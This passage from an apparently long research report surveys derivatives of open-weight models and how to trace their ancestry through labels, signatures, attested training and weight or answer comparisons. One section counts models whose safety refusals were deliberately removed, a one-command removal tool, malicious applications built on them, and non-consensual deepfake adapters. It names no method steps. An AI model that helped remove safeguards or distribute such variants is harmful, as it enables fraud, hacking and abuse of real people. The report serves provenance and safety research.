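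Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents, and English is usually one of them. The shorter list reflects the languages the modifier had in mind, but the model may still answer in the others. In the experiment by Nikkumbh and colleagues, the damage appeared in Korean even when the training data contained no Korean.

All these trees depend on what publishers declare. A derivative without a parent tag looks like an original, and a wrong tag puts a model in the wrong family.

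### Which variants people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measures downloads rather than counting repositories. A repository count gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users. The study used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted at most one download of a model per user per day. Trained annotators also established how 2,875 of the models had been made. Each of these had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, and together they accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

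Within this group, 21% of downloads went to models fine-tuned from an earlier one. Another 16% went to models with further pre-training, which continues the original kind of training on large amounts of new material, and 4% went to quantized copies. Models derived two or more times received 7%, but this figure is uncertain because the same chart divides the second round of changes into parts that add up to 16%.

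The sample consists of popular models, many of them famous originals, so derivatives may well have a larger share of the half of downloads outside the sample. The averages also cover five years, which hides a rapid change. Quantized models' share of the sample's downloads rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

Three organisations, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of downloads of models created in the last year of the data. They mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats. Longpre and colleagues compare them to cloud providers, because they turn new models into something an ordinary user can run.

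In Hugging Face's list of trending models in October 2026, DeepSeek's own copy of its latest Flash model had 117,000 downloads, while a quantized copy from a university laboratory had 1.38 million. Flint, another new model, had 14,000 downloads for the original and 178,000 for a repackaged copy. Both copies had about 12 times the downloads of the original. These counts cover about a month and include automated downloads, so they do not show how many people use each model. They still suggest that an original developer who watches only its own page can miss most of the distribution.

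Users also know less than they used to about how these models were trained. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose training data was named and publicly available, and by 2025 this had fallen to about 39%. For a derivative, the annotators considered only the data added in the latest step, so a model counted as having public training data could still have a parent whose data was undocumented.

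### Models with their safeguards removed

Three of the first 20 models on the October list had names that advertised the removal of their safeguards. One, a variant of Qwen3.8-27B, had 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for the official model.

The most detailed study of such variants is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), published in September. It covers repositories created between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, with Chinese and Japanese equivalents, and also collected everything published by 15 known producers. This gave them 17,727 candidates. They then had GPT-5 sort each one into one of five categories:

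| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original models with safety behaviour deliberately removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safety behaviour | 178 |
| False alarms | 5,367 |

Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but the copies are very unevenly spread. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people, more than nine per original. Without that producer, the average falls to 1.9.

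Producers and redistributors are mostly different people. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, of whom 61% had published a single model and only 24% also repackaged models. It also found at least 1,011 redistributors, but three accounts made 52% of the copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 2,905 copies, or 36%. It runs a partly automated service that takes requests from the public, so a single request can lead to a model being repackaged long after its release. Another of the three has published more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were in this dataset. It seems to convert almost anything, whether or not the safeguards are still in place.

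Production accelerated in November 2025, after a free tool reduced the work of removing safeguards to one command. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool's release, and an average of 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. About half of the new models were made with the tool.

### From a model to an application

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for applications that use such models. It kept 1,643 of 44,705 candidates because they include such a model, recommend one or select one by default. Of these, 37% are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and 16% are document-processing programs. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that they are designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on missing safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous because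 they could have legitimate or harmful uses.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This rise did not simply follow the supply of models, and it began before the new tool came out. 10a Labs attributes it to Ollama, a program that has its own registry of models and can download and start a model with a single command. Ollama is mentioned in the introductory files of 43% of the applications, and a direct download from Hugging Face in 14%. The timing fits this explanation, although interest in running models at home was probably growing anyway.

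One model in the study can be followed through the whole chain. The French company Mistral trained Mistral-Small-24B and published its weights. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models through its own servers, wanted a version that rarely refused. It commissioned one from the creator of Dolphin, a well-known family of models without safeguards, and reports that the result refuses 2.2% of the time. Redistributors, including mradermacher, then made 73 compressed copies of the Venice version.

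On GitHub, 77 repositories use the Venice edition or Venice's paid service. They include chatbots, coding assistants and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. No one in the chain has to tell Mistral, which developed the original model, about the copies or the applications. Venice can monitor customers of its paid service, but not applications that run their own copies of the model.

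The harmful part of an application may be outside the model's weights. One GitHub user built two hacking tools on an existing Dolphin model without training it further. The instructions, connected tools and interface made them hacking tools, so examining the weights would have shown only a model that many other applications also use.

### What remains after a deletion

If the Dolphin creator deleted the Venice edition, its page and original files would disappear, but the 73 copies would remain. Each is a complete set of weights under someone else's account and needs nothing from the original page to run. Copies in other registries and on private computers would also keep working. Any label naming the deleted repository as the parent would point to a missing page, so part of the record would be lost.

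A LoRA adapter, by contrast, does nothing without its base model. But popular base models have mirrors too. When MPT-7B, an ordinary base model, was no longer at its original address on Hugging Face, *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) used a copy from another account.

Compressing a model does not restore its safeguards, either. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests to 12 compressed models and their uncompressed versions. The compressed models answered 68.1% of the requests without refusing, and the uncompressed versions answered 71.9%.

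Deleting a redistributor's account can remove many copies at once. Triangle104, the second-largest redistributor, had made 936 of the copies (11%). After 10a Labs collected its data, the account disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs writes that these models persist as downstream copies, but it did not count how many. The other accounts' copies still average 2.1 per original, but some originals may have had no other redistributor and would now be harder to obtain. Some proposals for tracking variants begin with redistributors because a few accounts make so many of the copies.

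Models also spread from one hub to another. Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for models they had found on Hugging Face. A third of the models, 3,826, were on at least one of the five. Most were on two Chinese platforms, OpenCSG (2,473) and ModelScope (1,670). The search matched model and author names, so it would have missed renamed copies.

### How far to trust the counts

10a Labs relied on a single pass by one automated classifier. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so the false positive and false negative rates are unknown. The keyword search favours openly labelled models, and a producer could evade it by choosing a bland name. The study covers only public repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub, and GitHub's limit of 1,000 results per search cut off some of the Chinese and Japanese results.

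The count also includes only models whose refusals were removed deliberately. It excludes a company's customer-service model that lost some of its refusals during harmless fine-tuning, even if that model now answers as many harmful requests as one of the 3,471.

Using a different method, Lin and colleagues had counted 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face by July 2025. They built a network of 17,104 models and the datasets behind them, with links for fine-tuning, merging and copying. Then they trained a classifier on 2,436 models they had labeled from their descriptions. The classifier uses information about a model's relatives as well as its own description, so it can identify a model with an uninformative page if the maker lists a toxic dataset or an uncensored parent.

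Of the held-out labelled models that the classifier called uncensored, 98.9% had that label. Because the labels came from descriptions rather than behaviour, Lin and colleagues also tested 84 models identified as uncensored with 55 harmful requests each, and judged that all 84 were uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the requests without a refusal, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards.

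| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models created | January 2024 to March 2026 | Up to July 2025 |
| Candidates examined | 17,727 | 17,104 |
| Models counted, without datasets | 12,182 | 11,598 |
| Compressed copies among them | 8,164 (67%) | 8,647 (75%) |
| GitHub applications | 1,643 | 229 |
| Applications classed as malicious | 411 (25%) | 14 (6%) |

The similar totals are partly a coincidence. The periods overlap for only 18 months, and 10a Labs counts only models from which someone removed safety behaviour, while Lin and colleagues also include models that never had any safety training. The most downloaded "uncensored" model on their list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original model that Mistral published without safeguards. In both studies, between two thirds and three quarters of the repositories are compressed copies. This is probably the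 most reliable finding, since a copy's file format is easy to recognise.

The two studies disagree about how many of the applications are malicious. Two security professionals read the GitHub code for Lin and colleagues and found most of the applications benign, with 14 built for sexual role-play or stories. The newer study's figure of 25% came from a search about eight months later that covered types of application as well as model names, which could have brought in more hacking tools. Until people check a sample of the 411, the malicious share could lie between the two studies' figures or outside them.

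### Image adapters that imitate real people

The variants include image generators as well as language models. In the data of Laufer and colleagues, the image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most children of any model. People often customize such a model with a LoRA adapter that teaches it one style, object or face.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute report almost 35,000 publicly downloadable adapters and other variants made to depict an identifiable person. That is nearly three times the number of repositories in either study of language models. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each on average.

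Of these variants, 96% depicted women. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many of the variants had descriptions indicating that they were meant for making sexual images without consent. Making a variant took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer. The researchers worked from names, tags and descriptions, so their count would miss any adapter that its maker shared privately or published without saying whom it depicts.

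### Variants outside every count

All of these figures come from public pages, so they miss cases such as a hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines without publishing it. The public total also leaves out private repositories on Hugging Face. The download study by Longpre and colleagues included only models that were still public when they collected their data, so it omits models that had already been removed, even if they had spread widely.

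The model behind a public website can be just as hard to identify. Lin and colleagues found 188 sites that seemed to offer uncensored chat and looked for the underlying models in settings pages, user forums and network traffic. They identified models for 65 of the sites. One was the role-play service Muah.AI, which had renamed two Dolphin models "LLMv1" and "LLMv2". The researchers identified these only because users had discussed them on the service's Discord server.

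Variants of hosted models never appear on a hub because their weights stay with the provider. OpenAI, Microsoft and Thinking Machines can count the fine-tuned models on their own servers, but outsiders must rely on scattered remarks, such as Microsoft's mention of hundreds of customers with customized versions of two old models.

System prompts are probably the most numerous variants. If each of the roughly 18,000 organisations that used Azure OpenAI in late 2023 had written just one, they would have created more variants than either study of uncensored models found. A deployer can also rewrite a prompt several times in an afternoon, or have a program assemble a new one for each user, so it is unclear what should count as one variant.

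## What publishers declare about a model's origin

Most of what outsiders know about a model's ancestry comes from its publisher. The publisher can describe the model in prose, label its parent model, sign the files or attach a structured inventory. These provenance records differ in how far others can check them.

| Record | Contents | Who writes it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Free text on use, training, performance and risks | The publisher, often from a template | A reader with other evidence |
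| Parent label | The parent's name and the kind of change | The publisher | Anyone who has both models' weights |
| File hash | A fingerprint of one file | The publisher's or host's software | Anyone who has the file |
| Signature | A list of file hashes, sealed with a key | The publisher | Anyone who has the files and knows whose key to expect |
| AI bill of materials | A structured list of models, datasets, licences and settings | The publisher or a program | Software can check the format, but not the truth of the entries |

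### Model cards and parent labels

Model cards follow no fixed form. The 1.25 million that Laufer and colleagues collected ranged in length from 11 characters to 18 million. The parent label on Hugging Face is more regular, but it does not identify a version of the parent. If the parent's publisher later replaces the files, the label will point to a model that the derivative does not descend from.

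Most models on Hugging Face have no parent label. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found one on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. Only 7.1% had a training dataset listed in their metadata. The unlabelled 70% include both original models and derivatives whose publishers left the field empty.

In November 2026 Ritch checked 101 parent labels by measuring the distance between each model's weights and those of its listed parent. Unrelated models score about 1.57, and two of the models had that score. The label of gemma-2-2b-it-mic names Google's Gemma 2, and the label of Llama-3.2-0.5B-Instruct names a Llama model with one billion parameters. The evidence against the Llama label is weaker because the variant is apparently half its parent's size, and cutting parts out of a model and retraining it heavily can also make the distance as high as that between unrelated models.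 Meta made Llama-3.2-1B from a larger Llama in this way, and the measure doesn't detect that relationship either.

Another 11 models were related to their listed parent but closer to some other model. Eight of them, all from one series of training runs, listed the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B as their parent. Their weights differed from the chat version's by 9.5%, but from the base version's by only 0.09%. A base version normally hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests, so a reader who trusted the label would assume safety training that these models may never have had. Another model had "Base" in both its name and its label, but its weights matched the chat version's, so checking the name would not have revealed the mismatch. Ritch concludes only that the weights don't confirm these listings, not that the listings are wrong.

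Two contradictions in 101 labels is a rate of 2%, but Ritch did not choose the models at random. Even with a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. The audit also covered only parent models, so it gives no error rate for declared datasets or training methods.

Researchers rely on the same labels. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used declared parents as the correct answers when they tested a method on 176 models in *Witness Overlap*, but they warn that such metadata may be incomplete or inconsistent. Ritch found a published benchmark that lists Qwen2.5-7B as the parent of an Nvidia model, but the model's own card names a different parent, and he believes the benchmark is wrong.

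### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short number that a standard formula computes from every byte of a file. Changing one byte gives a completely different hash. Someone who downloads a model can therefore compute its hash and compare it with the published one to check that the files are identical. But hashes cannot show that two models are similar, because after even one minute of fine-tuning, a model's hash is as different from its parent's as an unrelated model's would be.

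Anyone who can replace a file on a web page can probably also replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature guards against this. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 and a specification of the format that June. OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1* covers a later release.

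*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that is separate from the model. This file lists the weights, configuration and other files with their hashes, and the signature covers the whole list. The format has an optional section for notes, but standard fields for training data, hardware and model version were still being planned. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) discusses signing such metadata.

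A signature is useful only if the person checking it knows who should have signed. With Sigstore, a signing service that OpenSSF supports, the checker enters the publisher's claimed identity and the login service that confirms it, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. A publisher can also sign with a key it made itself. Signatures made with that key prove that two files came from the same key holder, but they don't identify the holder.

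*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature on upload, before deployment and whenever the model is used as an input to another. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, Nvidia's NGC model catalogue is adopting it. Ordinary software gives a rough idea of how far voluntary signing spreads among individuals. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that only 9.65% of 399,520 code changes submitted by real users had a correct signature.

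### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that a company can find every product that contains a faulty one. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats for software bills of materials, now cover AI as well.

SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles, or sets of fields, for AI models and datasets. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the AI profile covers a model's identifiers, version, licence, architecture, evaluation results, training data, training settings and known risks. *AIBoMGen* (2026) refers to SPDX 3.0.1 and to CycloneDX's machine-learning format.

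*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared SPDX 3.0 with CycloneDX 1.6 in October 2025 and found that neither had dedicated fields for quantization or adapters. A publisher could mention them in a general comment, but software searching for all quantized copies of a faulty model would need a predictable field. Sharif says in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that both formats record lineage without a cryptographic check. A correctly formatted file that names a false parent model would therefore pass.

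Pepe and D'Amici (2026), in *AIGen*, report that software for generating standard-compliant inventories is still scarce. Their program takes information from MLflow, which teams use to log training runs, and uses search rules and a language model to fill in more. This saves work, but someone still has to check whatever the language model inferred.

### One model through three changes

Suppose a company fine-tunes Qwen3-8B to summarize medical appointments and publishes the result. A hobbyist merges it with a Korean-language variant of Qwen3-8B, and a redistributor compresses the merged model to 4 bits. A complete record would contain the following:

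| Step | Inputs to identify by hash | Process to describe | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | The Qwen3-8B files, the training data and the tokenizer | Method, adapter rank, learning rate, number of passes, and whether the adapter was added to the weights | Rarely: the data is often private, and small rounding differences accumulate |
| Merge | Both parents' weights | Merging formula, proportions, software version, and whose tokenizer and chat template the result uses | Probably, if both parents are still available |
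| Quantization | The merged weights and any calibration file | Precision of each part, software version and compiler settings | Yes, if the record is complete |

A hobbyist who merges a Korean variant with another model has to name both parents. Otherwise, someone tracing a fault in the Korean variant would never find the merged model. Each publisher should also add test results for the changed weights.

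All three can sign their files. A user can then confirm that the compressed model came from the redistributor and that nobody has altered it since. A signature proves who published the files and, if it covers the record, who made the claims in it, but it doesn't prove that those claims are true. The company's signature would still be valid if the company had trained on different records from those it listed, and the redistributor's would still be valid on a file made from some other model.

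An outsider can check the declared origin of a quantized model by repeating the quantization and comparing the hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. None recorded everything needed for a full check. The source weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148, and 19 model cards gave the version of llama.cpp, the quantization software. None gave the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, and GGUF has no field for these.

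One publisher offered 23 compressed versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, and Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of them from the information on the model card. The card gave only a general type for each version and omitted that the publisher had chosen a different precision for some of the tensors, the tables of weights that make up a model. Once Liu and Tsai copied those choices from the published files, the weights of all 23 matched exactly on an ordinary x86 processor. On an ARM processor, the 4-bit version matched only after they also turned off a compiler setting that combines multiplication and addition into one step, which changes the rounding. They never reproduced a 4-bit file made with an older version of the software, and their best attempt matched 170 of its 339 tensors.

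Some quantization programs first calibrate by running the model on sample text to find out which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai repeated this step with the same text and got values that typically differed from the publisher's by about 0.0055%, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file, not just name the text.

A checker who accepted small differences could miss deliberate changes. In one test, random alterations to up to 0.2% of the weights were indistinguishable from ordinary differences between software builds. Requiring an exact match avoids this problem, but a match only confirms that the redistributor quantized the named source honestly, and that source may be harmful.

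### Training that hardware can vouch for

Repeating someone else's fine-tune is rarely possible, so researchers have looked for ways to produce evidence during training. Attested training uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software that ran there.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, that produces a signed record of how a language model was trained. The hardware first hashes the training software. The software then loads the base model, tokenizer, settings and data, hashes each one, trains the model and hashes the result. The hardware signs all the hashes together. A customer can check the signature and compare the base model's hash with the one its developer published.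 The training data can remain private because the signed record contains only its hash.

Large datasets need special treatment. Training programs usually read records from disk in random order, and someone who controls the disk could change them during the run. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the results:

H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) (mod q)

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, h turns the record and its position into a large number, and q is a large prime. A product is the same in any order, so reading the records in random order does not affect H. But if someone alters or swaps records, H changes, because each factor depends on both the record and its position.

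For LoRA fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, which took about four and a half hours, this added 0.19% to the time when the dataset fitted in protected memory and 1.40% when it stayed on disk. The percentage is higher for shorter runs because the software has to hash the whole model regardless of training time. Hashing took about 29 seconds in the in-memory run, which would be 2.4% of a 20-minute job.

These percentages leave out the slowdown from confidential mode, an encrypted setting, because both the attested run and the comparison used it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured that slowdown for the company Confidential.ai in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. On eight B200 processors, confidential mode slowed the training of models with 41 and about 43 billion parameters by 10% to 13%. Adding PAL\*M's 1.4% would make the total roughly 12% to 15%, although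 the two measurements come from different hardware. Nearly all the slowdown came from encrypting traffic between processors, so a LoRA run on a single processor should slow down less.

The same system can attest a test result by binding the score to the model's hash. This would stop someone who modifies a model from presenting the original's score as the variant's. The system added 2.5% to 11.2% to the time needed to evaluate Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions.

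Not everyone has suitable hardware. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which deals with older GPUs, notes that most available trusted environments run on ordinary processors, where training a large model is often impractical. Users also have to trust Intel and Nvidia. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that nobody physically tampers with the machine, and they leave training across several machines to future work.

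### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation gave a certain result, and others can check it without seeing the private inputs. It does not depend on trusted hardware. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies this to LoRA fine-tuning, proving that the model made its prediction, calculated the error and updated the adapter according to the rules.

For a model with 3 billion parameters, proving one training step on one example took 122 seconds. Computing the commitments, coded values that fix the numbers in the calculation without revealing them, took another 156 seconds. If the time grew in proportion, proving a run of 2,500 examples repeated three times would take about 24 days, including commitments, while the training itself would take minutes.

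In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with current techniques, so they prove a test result instead. The trainer commits to a set of weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, and so cannot adjust the weights to suit them. The trainer then proves what score those weights achieve. An auditor could use this to test a private variant's refusals, for example, but the proof would not reveal the variant's parent or training data.

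| Method | Model size | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation of LoRA fine-tuning | 3.8 to 8 billion | 0.10% to 2.27% more time | Chantasantitam and colleagues |
| Hardware attestation of full training | 124 million | 0.01% to 5.61% more time | Chantasantitam and colleagues |
| Hardware attestation of quantization | 8 billion | 4.81% more time | Chantasantitam and colleagues |
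| Confidential mode, eight processors | 41 and about 43 billion | 10% to 13% slower | Asad and Grunseid |
| Proof of one LoRA step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 278 to 803 seconds, including commitments | *VeriLoRA* |
| Proof of a test result, main operations only | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

Checking takes under four seconds in VeriLoRA and under half a second in zkLLMPoT, the two cryptographic systems. Of these methods, only hardware attestation now has low enough overhead to cover an ordinary fine-tuning run from start to finish.

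### Objections and replies

These records are mostly voluntary, and rates of labelling and signing are low. Laws can require some documentation, as the EU AI Act does, but better defaults in common software might also help a lot. Of the 19 model cards that gave a llama.cpp version, 18 came from two publishers' templates. The quantization program already writes calibration details into many files, and could also record its own version and settings if GGUF had fields for them.

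Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, is an encouraging precedent. After a decade of work, independent rebuilds exactly reproduce more than 96% of its packages, according to figures that Liu and Tsai cite. But Debian's contributors share one build system, while people who publish models use many different tools.

Publishers could fairly object that some records take too much time or money, but others take little of either. Small publishers can sign a model with free software and a single command. A fine-tuning program already has the parent's files and the training settings, so it could automatically record a hash of those files and the settings with almost no extra work. Documenting where the training data came from, repeating safety tests and renting confidential hardware all take more time or money. It would be reasonable to expect the parent's hash and the settings from everyone,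 and the more demanding evidence only from publishers whose models serve many people or sensitive uses.

Records are also easy to remove. A publisher can edit a card, delete a label or leave out the separate signature file, and llama.cpp has an option for hiding the calibration details. Deployers can respond by refusing files without a valid signature from a publisher they know. This would let a hospital confirm that it is running its supplier's model, but an investigator trying to identify a parent model that the publisher wants to hide would still have to work from the variant's weights or answers.

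## Working out a model's ancestry from its weights or answers

Fine-tuning starts from a parent model's weights and usually changes them only a little. The resemblance between the two models' weights remains even if the publisher deletes the parent label and the signature, so an investigator can use it to check whether a declared parent is the real one or to look for an undeclared one.

How much can be learned about a model's ancestry depends on access. Anyone who has the weights can compare the files directly. Someone who can run the model on their own machine can also compare its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. Some APIs report the probability of each token, and others return only text.

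| Access | What the investigator compares | What current methods can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers in the files | Relatedness, direction of descent within a known family, family trees, the proportions of some merges |
| Activations | Internal responses to the same texts | Relatedness |
| Output probabilities | How well each model predicts chosen texts | A tree with directions, if the investigator knows the original model and the training tasks |
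| Text alone | Answers to the same prompts | Relatedness, and trees without directions |

Two models are related if one model's weights descend from the other's, or if both descend from a common ancestor. It is harder to tell which model descends from the other than whether they are related, because most similarity measures give the same result in either order.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of weights

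Subtracting one model's weights from another's works only if the two have the same shape, and even then the result can mislead. Swapping two neurons together with their connections moves many numbers in the file but changes none of the model's answers. Spanner, the program Ritch used to audit parent labels, measures a distance that ignores such differences and also works between models of different sizes.

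Spanner first removes arbitrary scaling. Many layers multiply their input by a set of constants before applying a matrix. Doubling a constant and halving the matching row of the matrix leaves the result unchanged, so the program multiplies the constants into the matrix and keeps only the product.

Next, Spanner needs coordinates that both models share. The models' internal channels can differ in number and order, but every language model turns tokens into vectors at the start and vectors back into tokens at the end. Spanner therefore finds the tokens that all the compared models have in common (24,554 in the main experiments) and describes each layer by tables with one row and one column per shared token. These tables record how strongly the layer links one token to another. An attention layer gets two tables, and an MLP layer, which processes each position in the text separately, gets three.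 Reordering neurons or rotating the internal coordinates doesn't change the tables. Each table would have about 600 million entries, so Spanner compresses it to 16,384 numbers. In Ritch's checks, this compression changed the final distance by less than 0.001.

The last step compares the spans of the layers. The span of a set of layers is everything one can produce by adding them together in any proportions. Two closely related models have almost the same span, while the spans of unrelated models are nearly perpendicular. The distance is the angle between them:

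D = arccos( s / √(r₁ × r₂) )

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of independent layers in the two models, and s measures how much their spans overlap, counted in layers. The result is 0 when the spans are identical and arccos(0), or about 1.571, when they have nothing in common.

Ritch tested the formula by deleting 4 of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. The shortened model shares 24 layers with the original, so the fraction is 24/√(24 × 28) = √(24/28) = 0.926, and the predicted angle is arccos(0.926) = 0.388. The measured distance matched this to five decimal places. Ritch also duplicated eight layers, which adds nothing to the span, and the distance stayed at zero apart from rounding error.

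Fine-tuned models had a median distance of 0.141 from their parents, and unrelated models were about 1.568 apart. An 8-bit copy of one model was 0.020 from the original, and a 4-bit copy was 0.258 from it. The 4-bit copy is further from its source than a typical fine-tune is from its parent, so the distance can show that two models are related but not how one of them was changed.

### Comparing answers instead of weights

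*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method that geneticists use to compare populations. Prompts stand in for genes, and their possible continuations stand in for alleles, the variants of a gene. Each model continues the same 128 text fragments 32 times each, which takes 4,096 short queries. The fragments come from collections of mathematics or program code and break off after 20 to 100 characters. Famous phrases would be useless because all models complete them the same way. The method compares only the first four characters of each continuation, so it works even when models divide words into tokens differently.

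If P₁(a|g) is the share of model 1's continuations of fragment g that begin with a, the similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² )

with each sum running over all fragments and continuations. The distance is −log S. Suppose there is only one fragment. Model 1 continues it with "plus" in 75% of attempts and "minus" in 25%, while model 2 uses each half the time. The top of the fraction is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the bottom is √(0.625 × 0.5) = 0.559. The similarity is therefore 0.894 and the distance 0.11.

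Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open and 45 closed models, and the groups largely matched the known families. Chat interfaces add hidden text around the user's prompt, so two models may not be continuing the same fragment. Only 14 of the closed models accepted a bare fragment, and the researchers analysed the rest separately.

### Results on 83 known parents and children

Ritch ran both methods on 117 models from 34 documented lineages. The models included 83 pairs in which one was trained from the other's weights, and 2,625 unrelated pairs from different laboratories. Such tests are usually scored by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair gets a smaller distance than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect measure scores 1.

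Spanner scored 0.9994 and PhyloLM 0.912, which means that Spanner puts about 6 in 10,000 such comparisons in the wrong order and PhyloLM about 880. With thresholds that let through 1% of the unrelated pairs, Spanner found 82 of the 83 children and PhyloLM found 55. Adding 3,807 pairs of models from the same laboratory with no documented relationship lowered these counts to 78 for Spanner and 51 for PhyloLM at the same false positive rate.

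Ritch designed Spanner and chose these models, 87 of which belong to the Qwen family. Another team had assembled 150 pairs for its own method, AWM. On those pairs, AWM scored a perfect 1.000, Spanner scored 0.991, and REEF, which compares activations, scored 0.778. However, AWM cannot compare models that use different tokenizers.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) distinguishes models with independent origins, models in the same series (such as different sizes of one release), and variants of a shared base. The hardest part of its benchmark is telling the first two apart. On that part, Spanner scored 0.889, while the paper's own method scored 0.850 as published and 0.770 when Ritch reran it. The difficulty is partly one of definition, because laboratories mostly pre-train the models in a series separately and their weights may share no ancestry.

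### Weight descent and distillation

A distilled student imitates its teacher's answers but has none of the teacher's weights, so methods that compare weights should give different results for the pair than methods that compare answers. Ritch collected cases in which they do. The distances below are medians.

| Relationship | Pairs | Spanner | PhyloLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its parent | 59 | 0.141 | 0.249 |
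| Student and the model it started from | 11 | 0.478 | 0.523 |
| Student and teacher | 4 (Spanner), 7 (PhyloLM) | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Student's starting model and teacher | 4 (Spanner), 7 (PhyloLM) | 1.568 | 0.796 |
| Model before and after continued pre-training | 9 | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Model before and after pruning and distillation | 2 | 1.565 | 0.441 |
| Unrelated models, same laboratory | 3,807 | 1.568 | 0.779 |
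| Unrelated models, different laboratories | 2,625 | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Spanner places students as far from their teachers as unrelated models, which is correct for their weights. Ritch recommends pairing it with PhyloLM to detect the imitation, but the results give only weak support for that. The students were no closer to their teachers (a PhyloLM distance of 0.987) than the models they had started from (0.796). With seven cases and very wide margins of error, it means little which distance is larger. Unrelated models from one laboratory were also closer to each other than students were to their teachers, probably because they share training data. A small PhyloLM distance combined with a large Spanner distance is a reason to look for distillation, but it can't establish that distillation occurred.

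Published results on "distilled" models need careful reading for the same reason. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) counts six distilled students as unrelated to the models they imitate, because they inherit no weights from them. Other benchmarks count distilled models as related to the models whose weights they started from. Both conventions define descent by inherited weights, but a success rate for distillation measures how often a method correctly finds no relationship under the first and how often it detects a real one under the second.

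A model may have inherited behaviour from another model even if its weights don't descend from that model's. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, a habit of answering in German passed from one model to another through lists of numbers.

### Testing a model that returns only text

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test of whether one model descends from another. A company that finds a fault in a base model could use it to check which of the models it uses descend from that base. The test sends the suspected descendant and the possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often the first tokens of their answers match. Unrelated models also match some of the time, so the test measures how often the suspected descendant matches a set of control models too. It reports descent only if the suspected descendant matches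 the possible parent significantly more often than it matches any of the controls.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 500. The difference of 0.12 is more than five times its standard error of about 0.022, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the calculation doesn't account for other causes of agreement. Two medical models trained separately on similar records might agree just as often, and if the controls were general-purpose models, that agreement would look like descent.

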